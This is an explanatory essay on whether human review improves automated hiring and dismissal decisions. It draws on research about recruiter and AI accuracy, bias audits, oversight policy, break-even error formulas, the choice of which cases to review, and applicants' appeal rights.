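The results may not apply to other kinds of work either. Jabarian, who became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study, says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. A month is also a short time to judge a hire, even in an industry with very high turnover.

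In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 interviews with applicants for American technology jobs, using the same criteria. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had changed jobs, left unemployment or reached a senior position. The share of women on the AI's shortlists was also over ten percentage points higher, and the share of people from under-represented racial groups was over seven points higher.

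The recruiters made some familiar mistakes. Their scores varied with the time of day, and an applicant's first answer affected how they judged the later ones. They also gave applicants similar scores, which made good and bad applicants harder to tell apart.

This is a more serious challenge to human decisions, but it has two weaknesses. First, success on LinkedIn partly reflects what other employers look for, rather than how well someone would do the advertised job. If those employers use similar software, the tool may be predicting that software's choices as well as the applicants' ability. Second, the tool had learned from more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so the study compared individual recruiters with something closer to the pooled judgement of many people. That is a good reason to use the tool, but it gives little reason to think human judgement is worthless.

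Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to the whole comparison. They argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, an employer that trains a ranker on how long people stay has redefined a good employee as one who stays. Predicting this more accurately doesn't show that it was the right thing to predict. But they also accept that people often review algorithmic output badly, so their argument supports keeping some decisions away from software more than it supports adding a reviewer.

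### Less bias on average, but the same victims

Hiring without AI can discriminate too, so it isn't a neutral standard for judging software. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2021) reports the correspondence experiment that Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed. The experiment randomised the characteristics of fictitious applicants to large American companies, so a difference in responses to Black and white names shows the effect of the name. A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of an employer making contact by 2.1 percentage points.

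Companies varied widely around this average. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues found no significant average gap between men and women, but that gap varied more between companies than the racial gap did. This kind of experiment can't show whether a person or an automated filter turned an application down, so it measures employers' whole hiring processes rather than human prejudice alone.

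Researchers test language models in a similar way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants' résumés per model and subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises two earlier audits. In the larger one, from 2025, An and colleagues tested leading models on over 360,000 randomised résumés and found that the models gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 audit found that software for matching résumés to jobs favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons.

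These results don't establish whether models discriminate more or less than employers. Kline's team counted actual contacts, whereas a lower score may or may not lose someone an interview, depending on the cut-off. The direction of bias also depends on the product, since the commercial tool in Avery's study favoured women and minorities relative to the recruiters. According to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), the effects of an audit's design can be about as large as the demographic bias it is meant to measure. An employer should therefore test its own tool on its own vacancies, and in more than one way.

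Even if a model is less biased than employers on average, it can do more harm to some people. Suppose 100 Black applicants each apply to ten employers that contact equally qualified white applicants 25% of the time. Without discrimination, they would get 250 contacts from their 1,000 applications. If their contact rate is 2.1 percentage points lower, they get 21 fewer contacts, but different employers reject different people, so few applicants lose more than one or two.

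Now suppose all ten employers adopt the same model, and the gap falls to one point. The applicants lose only ten contacts between them. But if the model undervalues a college that four of the applicants attended, those four may lose all ten, leaving them with no contacts at all even though average discrimination has fallen by more than half.

This is the best reply to the argument from accuracy. Human reviewers may make more mistakes than the model, but if they make different ones, an applicant rejected by one employer still has a chance with the next. The reply works only if reviewers read rejected applications and disagree with some of the model's scores. If ten recruiters each interview only the top applicants on the same list, the applicants at the bottom are rejected by all ten.

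### How review can excuse bad software

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that promising human oversight lets governments adopt software they would otherwise have to reject. This second objection would apply even if reviewers did no harm themselves. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies, of which 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. He argues that people can't reliably provide any of these protections.

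An agency might want a human reviewer because it doesn't trust a tool to be accurate, or because the tool leaves out something important. In either case, Green thinks the agency should fix the tool or stop using it. Adding a reviewer eases the public's worry without fixing either problem, because people tend to override software in the wrong cases and give extra weight to whatever it emphasises.

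Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors in the score. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, since a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences.

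Review can also let an organisation take credit for a tool without taking responsibility for it. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers received. The service praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics raised concerns, it called the output a "second opinion" that staff had to review. An employer could do the same by advertising its ranker as fairer than recruiters and then blaming a recruiter for a bad rejection.

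Green adds that better reviewers wouldn't solve this. If a tool violates people's rights even when it is accurate, effective review only makes it harder to argue against using it. Call-centre software that correctly detects an employee's low mood would be intrusive even if a manager checked every result.

One reply to Green's objection is that laws can require human review without treating it as sufficient. The EU's AI Act requires providers both to test high-risk systems and to make human oversight possible. Under Title VII, a recruiter's involvement doesn't excuse a discriminatory test. The objection is strongest where a person's involvement releases an employer from other duties, as it can under California's privacy rules and the GDPR's Article 22.

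The evidence is also more mixed than the general conclusion suggests. Green cites a study of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the other evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, so although it justifies requiring proof that a particular kind of review works, it doesn't show that no kind of review can work.

### Evidence before use

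Green would replace the general reliance on human reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, Green would let software make most or all of the decisions. If it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, only people should decide. In other cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence that the algorithm works, but Green does not assume that a serious decision needs a reviewer.

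An agency that wants people and software to work together would have to test the combination before using it. Developers would start with members of the public in a laboratory, because these studies are quick and cheap, and then test the staff who would use the tool. The agency would also plan how to monitor the staff and the tool after launch. It would then publish its justification and evidence, and could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had approved it.

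For the payroll vacancy, this would mean testing whether recruiters choose better clerks with the ranker than without it. This is much harder than checking the ranker's own accuracy, but it measures what an employer needs to know. The public approval stage is harder to apply to private companies. A regulator could perhaps inspect the evidence for widely sold products, and a works council could do so for tools that manage existing staff, but neither would have the democratic authority Green wants.

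Approval before use can also become a formality. Canadian departments already assess their systems in advance and publish the results, yet the Knockri assessment rated the effects of a hiring decision as small. Institutional oversight would work better only if someone outside the organisation could reject its justification for using a system.

### A right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for a right to have a person decide: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the value of individual and reasoned judgement, and wider effects on society, such as shifts in power. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. People also design and implement every automated system, so the question is when they take part.

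Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a score is calibrated if the predicted chances match what happens, so that about 70% of the applicants given a 70% chance of doing well actually do. Huq's right is broader and includes due process, privacy and equality. Under it, the payroll applicant could challenge the ranker as badly designed or unfair, but couldn't insist that a recruiter review her application just because software had rejected her.

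The Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that individual appeals can make decisions less accurate overall. If wealthy parents are the most likely to appeal low but correct grades, and reviewers give in to some of them, the number of wrong grades rises. A challenge to the grading tool itself could help every student with a wrong grade, including those whose parents would never complain.

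Huq acknowledges that machines shouldn't evaluate employees if no good measure of their performance exists, and shouldn't make ethically charged judgements. That would probably rule out using them for many dismissals for misconduct, where a manager has to judge intentions and excuses. Huq thinks machines can feasibly make hiring decisions, because employers make many of them and have past data to learn from. But the article concentrates on government decisions, so its case for private employment is less developed.

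Calibration is also hard to check in hiring, because employers don't see how rejected applicants would have performed. A ranker could predict well for everyone who scored above 75 and be badly wrong about those who scored 71. To find out, the employer would have to hire some applicants with low scores, or at least assess them in another way.

A right to a good tool may also fail to help the person an error has already harmed. Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one person looked into the result. A lawsuit that improved the system might have protected later applicants, but Taylor needed someone to correct her own record.

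### What review costs

The call-centre experiment is a rare case in which delay was measured. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.69 days after an AI interview and 2.58 days after an interview with a recruiter. The AI interviewed applicants slightly sooner, but they then had to wait for a recruiter to review the recording. The median time from first contact with the company to starting work was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Applicants in this industry often apply to several recruiters at once, so a delay of a few days can mean losing a good candidate.

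Most of that delay was probably waiting rather than work, since even a full interview lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. A company could shorten the wait by giving reviewers more time or letting them handle promising candidates first. Jabarian and Henkel also estimated that a human interview cost $2.48 to $6.37, depending on local wages, and an AI interview $1.30 to $3.03, plus a set-up fee. These figures are adjusted estimates rather than the company's accounts. They also leave out the time recruiters spent reviewing the AI's interviews, so the cost of that review can't be worked out from them.

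A rough calculation suggests that reading rejected applications is affordable for many jobs. Reading 950 applications at two minutes each would take nearly 32 hours. At $40 an hour, roughly what Dell'Acqua's freelance recruiters earned, that would cost $1,267, or $158 for each of eight hires. Spending five hours on a proposed dismissal would cost $200, little compared with several months of lost pay. The expense is harder to defend when a vacancy attracts 10,000 applications, or when two minutes isn't long enough to notice anything the software missed.

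Reviewers also disagree with one another. In Avery and colleagues' study, all four recruiters scored a random sample of 100 candidates, and their scores had a correlation of 0.66. The researchers call this high agreement, but one recruiter's scores explain less than half of the variation in another's. An applicant near the cut-off could therefore succeed or fail depending on who reviews her case.

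Software isn't perfectly consistent either. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) describes a test of screening in which one AI agent represents the applicant and another represents the employer. Some of the résumés selected in one run weren't selected in the next. But an employer can cheaply run software ten times and average the results, while ten human reviewers cost ten times as much as one.

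The most worrying effect of requiring human review may be that employers avoid it by dropping software that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose a ranker wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants, while recruiters working without it reject 40%. If mandatory review makes the ranker too expensive and the employer drops it, wrongful rejections rise by a third. Flint, Michigan, similarly gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes, though because of public pressure rather than a review rule, and Huq reports that people found far fewer without it. A law could reduce the incentive to drop such software by giving rejected applicants the same right to have a decision reviewed, whether a person or software made it.

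Employers might also keep the tool and disguise how they use it by adding a token approver. Green warns that restrictions on solely automated decisions may encourage this, but bases the warning on incentives and does not count how many organisations have done it. If Green is right, a badly enforced rule could be worse than none, because the employer pays for a reviewer and the applicant still gets no real review.

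### What the alternatives can prevent

Critics of mandatory review usually favour other safeguards, but each also leaves some people unprotected. The table compares these safeguards with review of individual cases. Its entries are judgements based on how each measure works.

| Measure | Harm it can prevent | Harm it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | An employer adopts a tool that predicts badly or disadvantages a group | Errors in unusual cases that the test left out, or after the software changes |
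| Outcome audits | A disparity between groups continues unnoticed | Harm before the audit, and errors that affect all groups equally |
| Explanation to the applicant | A factual error goes unchallenged | Errors she can't recognise, or that nobody has to correct |
| Prohibition | Any harm from the banned tool | Harm from the human decisions that replace it |
| Human review of each case | An error visible in one file goes uncorrected | Patterns across many files, and the reviewer's own errors |

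An audit might not catch that the system overlooked the payroll applicant's certificate, but a test before use would if it included two-column résumés like hers. An explanation that listed "no payroll certificate" would also let her spot the mistake at once, though she would still need someone to correct it. She would be less likely to notice a penalty for time spent raising children, because "less recent experience" may look like a reasonable explanation.

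Giving the reviewer an explanation can make human review worse. Several studies that Green cites found that explanations led people to trust software more even when its recommendation was wrong. An applicant can make better use of an explanation, because she knows her own history and has a strong reason to look for mistakes.

Banning a tool makes most sense when using it is itself wrong, as the EU decided about emotion recognition at work, but a ban is a poor remedy for ordinary inaccuracy. Banning résumé rankers would remove their errors and the risk of many employers sharing the same ones, but someone would still have to choose 50 applications from 1,000. Employers would go back to processes like those Kline's team tested, in which a Black applicant's name alone reduced her chance of a reply.

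## What does an effective review need?

Whether a review reduces errors depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose e is 10%, d is 40% and f is 5%. In 1,000 reviews, the reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 errors but creates 45 new ones among the 900 correct outputs, which leaves the company with five more errors than it would have had without review. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 80 errors and creates 40, because there are more errors to find and fewer correct outputs to change by mistake.

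### The break-even point

The two sides are equal when the software's error rate, e, is f ÷ (d + f). Review helps when the error rate is above this figure and does harm when it is below.

| Reviewer | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| Corrects 40% of errors, spoils 5% of right outputs | 11.1% |
| Corrects 80% of errors, spoils 5% of right outputs | 5.9% |
| Corrects 40% of errors, spoils 1% of right outputs | 2.4% |

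When the software is mostly right, an employer gains more by preventing bad overrides than by getting the reviewer to catch twice as many errors. The employer could ask the reviewer to justify overrides with reasons that a colleague can verify, such as a certificate that appears on the résumé but not in the software's record.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) similarly argue in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that the reviewer must be more accurate than the software on the cases they review. They tested this with software that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The software was right in about 93% of the cases sent to review, and simulated reviewers began to help once their accuracy was somewhere between 90% and 95%. An employer therefore has to compare the reviewer and the software on the cases sent to review, because overall averages can mislead.

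### Where impact enters

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. To weigh them, let H be the harm of an error the reviewer corrects, K the harm of an error the reviewer creates, and c the cost of a review. Review is then worthwhile if

e × d × H > (1 − e) × f × K + c

The first reviewer creates more errors than they correct, but having them review proposed dismissals at $200 each can still be worthwhile. If wrongly firing someone does $50,000 of harm and keeping a poor performer does $10,000, each review prevents $2,000 of expected harm and costs $650, including the harm of new errors. If both errors do $50,000 of harm, each review costs $2,450, more than the $2,000 of harm it prevents.

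Impact also affects how likely the software must be to be right before its result can go unreviewed. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for this, in which every error causes the same loss L, each review costs c, and a result is still wrong with probability r after review. A case is worth reviewing if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L. Suppose r is 6% and a review costs $200. With a loss of $1,000, the employer should review cases in which the software is less than 74% likely to be right. With a loss of $50,000, the threshold rises to 93.6%. It never passes 94% however large the loss, because above 94% the software is more reliable than the review.

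### Which cases to review

Employers tend to give the most attention to candidates they are about to accept. The ICO, a British regulator, describes hiring processes in which a manager considers a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low score.

The next table compares four ways to choose which of 1,000 rejections to review, when 100 of them are wrong. The reviewer again corrects 40% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs. The shares of wrong rejections in the last two rows are invented.

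| Rejections reviewed | Wrong ones among them | Corrected | New errors | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 45 | 5 more |
| 200 at random | 20 | 8 | 9 | 1 more |
| 200 whose applicants asked | 40 | 16 | 8 | 8 fewer |
| 200 the software was least sure of | 60 | 24 | 7 | 17 fewer |

The best test of having people review only uncertain cases is a fact-checking experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had about 2,000 American adults judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with a bonus for each correct answer. An AI model estimated the probability that each statement was true. In some rounds, the AI decided the statements for which its estimate was fairly certain, and people decided the rest.

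| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI if fairly sure, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI if fairly sure, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

People improved accuracy only when they left the easy cases to the AI. Their role shrinks as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues predict that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would get 86.4% of statements right on its own, and that people deciding every case with its help would get 83.0% right. Sending people only the 13.9% of statements on which they should do better would raise accuracy to 86.7%, just 0.3 percentage points above the AI alone. These predictions assume that people respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's.

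Fact-checkers can look up the right answer and use it to adjust the AI's confidence. An employer can't do this properly for a résumé ranker, because the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The ranker may also be wrong with high confidence. If it missed the payroll applicant's certificate, it might give her a score far below the borderline, and a recruiter who reads only borderline cases would never see her application.

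Confidence is an even poorer guide when the data are unfamiliar, as when a vendor trains a ranker on one employer's applicants and sells it to another. When Yu and colleagues applied their software to ten other river stations, its check for unfamiliar data flagged every case, so the fallback was to review everything. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations, but only if there were unlimited reviewers who never made mistakes.

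The threshold for review can also differ by type of decision. Yu and colleagues treated missing a dangerously warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. With a perfect reviewer, a "safe" prediction deserves review if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a "danger" prediction only if that chance is above 33%. An employer could similarly review a recommended dismissal if there is even slight doubt about it, but accept most recommendations to keep someone without review.

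*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a way to select decisions for bias review. A program changes each person's protected characteristics to those of the advantaged group, scores the person again and notes whether the decision changes. On census data about income, reviewing 5% of decisions selected this way found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. But Barach counted people as harmed only if the program could change their result, so the test doesn't show whether the method finds other mistakes. The method also misses any stand-in for a protected characteristic that nobody listed.

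Random sampling corrects few errors, but it's the only one of the three partial methods that can estimate how many there are. If careful checking finds that 20 of 200 randomly chosen rejections were wrong, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 15%. A random sample can also turn up errors the software was confident about. An employer could spend most of its reviewers' time on uncertain cases and requests, and keep some for a random sample.

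Rejected applicants who request a review may be more likely than average to have been wrongly rejected, since someone who holds the certificate has more reason to ask than someone who lacks it. In the table, though, 60 of the 100 wrongly rejected applicants never ask, perhaps because they don't expect a review to help or have already found another job. Even a perfect reviewer can't help them if the employer reviews only on request.

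### Four conditions for effective oversight

The reviewer's d and f depend partly on the job the employer gives them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The table illustrates these conditions with examples from employment.

| Condition | Meaning | Someone who lacks it |
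|---|---|---|
| Power to act | Can change the system or its effects enough to matter | A recruiter who can approve a shortlist but not add to it |
| Access to information | Knows enough about the case, the system and the options | A manager who sees "71" and nothing else |
| Self-control | Can choose an action, carry it out and stay attentive | A recruiter on the 900th file of the day |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk | A site manager who welcomes every dismissal |

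Sterz and colleagues regard the first three as the conditions for moral responsibility, so a person who lacks any of them can't review effectively or fairly be blamed. People in that position may see themselves the same way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash.

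The four conditions come from philosophy, psychology and law rather than from trials, and Sterz and colleagues call for empirical work to refine them. Effectiveness is also a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each condition a particular decision needs.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Judging before seeing the score.** Someone who sees a low score first may notice mainly the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people think about a case for themselves partly countered this effect, though participants liked the system less. In the fact-checking study, hiding the AI's estimate altogether lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when people decided every case, but made no significant difference when they decided only the uncertain ones.

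An employer could let reviewers record their own judgement before showing them the score, but they may then cling to that judgement. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants' main fault was overconfidence in their own information. Correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would have added only 0.1. Seeing the output first is not always harmful, either. At Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters made the most balanced selections when they looked at the recommendations and then searched for other candidates themselves.

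An effective review makes it easy to override the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. A form that requires a written reason for overriding the software, but not for agreeing with it, may have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may accept an output they doubt if overriding it means filing a report. An employer that wants reasons should ask for them whether the reviewer agrees or overrides.

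**Training and expertise.** Sterz and colleagues cite research that found practice with deliberately faulty outputs can help people recognise errors later, but they note that training's benefits are inconsistent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public and found initial evidence that training reduces automation bias. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, so training may not explain the difference.

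Experts doing their own kind of work seem less prone to automation bias. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found the bias and four didn't. All four used experts on familiar tasks, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. But experts can still be misled. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience.

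A reviewer needs enough time to read the personnel file, but it's unclear whether extra time improves the review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that time pressure should in theory make people rely more on software, but that experimental results conflict. People also don't always use the time they have. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave even odds.

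### Remedies that rest on reasoning

Reviewers need to see the original evidence to catch errors in the software's record of it. If the software wrongly recorded "no certificate", a recruiter who sees only that record can't find the mistake. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that reviewers must also notice the information and interpret it correctly. Colorado requires reviewers to consider the primary evidence, but no trial seems to have measured how many more hiring errors they catch when they do.

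Similar arguments support making reviewers independent. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward reviewers for quickly accepting the software's output. They also applied their framework to a hiring process with two official overseers and saw a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

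Reviewers also need protection if they disagree with the software. The EDPS notes that they may fear the consequences of an override if the software later proves right. According to Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not suffer for overriding a system. This is reasonable, but it protects bad overrides as well as good ones. An employer can resolve the problem by never penalising a single override and by retraining reviewers whose overrides are repeatedly wrong.

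How well reviewers pay attention may depend on the work itself. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at watching passively for long periods. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of job design, recommends giving overseers stimulating work and some autonomy. A recruiter who reviews 30 varied cases between interviews will probably do better than one who confirms rejections all day, though this is a guess.

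### How to check a review

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as signal detection, the problem of telling real alarms from false ones. An employer that takes this view needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly overturn. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it measures neither. In each case in the next table, reviewers reverse 20 of 1,000 rejections.

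| Situation | Wrong rejections before | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Good software, careless reviewer | 20 | 1 | 19 | 38 |
| Poor software, deferential reviewer | 200 | 16 | 4 | 188 |

A 2% override rate could therefore result from excellent software, perfunctory human review, or both. The ICO's early guidance sensibly treated routine agreement as a warning sign when reviewers also couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed the outputs.

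Seeded errors measure d directly. The employer slips fictitious applications with known mistakes into the queue, such as a résumé whose certificate the software has missed, and counts how many the reviewer catches. It should also add correct rejections to measure f. If the reviewer catches eight of 20 seeded errors, d is about 40%, but with so few cases it could be from 20% to 65%. Seeded errors may also be more obvious than real ones, which would make the estimate of d too high.

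In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the score or the first result. If the first reviewers agree with the software in 98% of cases and blind reviewers in only 80%, the score is probably influencing the first reviewers. To learn whether that influence helps, the employer must find out who was right in the disputed cases. It should also have two blind reviewers judge some of the same files, since recruiters often disagree even without software.

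Reversal rates are most useful if the employer assigns cases to reviewers at random. If one reviewer reverses 2% of 500 rejections and another reverses 12% of a similar 500, they must have made at least roughly 50 errors between them, though the rates don't show which reviewer made them. Comparing men's and women's reversal rates can reveal selective override, but the comparison can be misleading when the numbers are small. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives an example in which four of ten men and three of ten women get an interview. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule because of one person. According to Mondaq, the ICO expects employers to review automated recruitment for bias every month. A month's reversals may be too few to interpret, so employers should also add up the figures over longer periods.

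Later outcomes are the most convincing evidence of whether a review works, but they take the longest to collect. An employer can compare people it hired because of an override with those the software recommended, as Hoffman and colleagues did. This comparison leaves out applicants whose rejections were upheld, unless the employer interviews or hires a few of them at random.

All these checks depend on good records. The ICO's *Human review*, a list of measures for auditors, includes a log of overrides with reasons, a manageable caseload and independent reviewers. Such a list is easy to complete, but Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see a difficult choice between simple checklists that may not work and tests that take a lot of resources. Employers seem not to have published any trial of seeded errors or blind second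 reviews in hiring, so it is unclear how well these checks work there.

### Who appeals, and what they need to know

There also seem to be no published figures on how many rejected applicants ask for a review when they can. The number matters because people drop out at each step towards an appeal. Suppose software wrongly rejects 100 applicants. Of these, 80 read the notice, 40 of them can tell from it that something is wrong, 20 of those ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects 10 cases. A perfect reviewer would raise the total to 20, but a notice clear enough for all 80 readers to spot the mistake would do the same and probably cost less.

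An applicant needs to know the actual grounds for a decision to contest it. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026. Thornhill points out that an applicant can do little if she learns only that an employer considered "employment information". If she learns from the notice that the software found four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can check the record, question whether the employer applied the requirement properly, or argue that the months the software ignored were relevant.

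Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a score from the employer's reasons for acting on it. The payroll applicant may have scored 71 because the software found no certificate, but the employer rejected her because it considers nobody below 75. She needs both facts to know what to correct and whether the correction could change the result. Thornhill's other proposals include protecting people from avoidable harm while a review is pending and recording, during the review, what the reviewer considers.

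A low number of appeals is no better evidence of good decisions than a low number of overrides. Current employees may not appeal for fear of annoying a manager, and people who write confidently may be more likely to appeal. An employer can check for these patterns by comparing the people who appeal with everyone it rejected.

The employer can also use successful appeals to help applicants who never appealed. If a reviewer finds that the software missed the payroll applicant's certificate because her résumé had two columns, the employer can search for other rejected résumés with that layout and reopen those cases.
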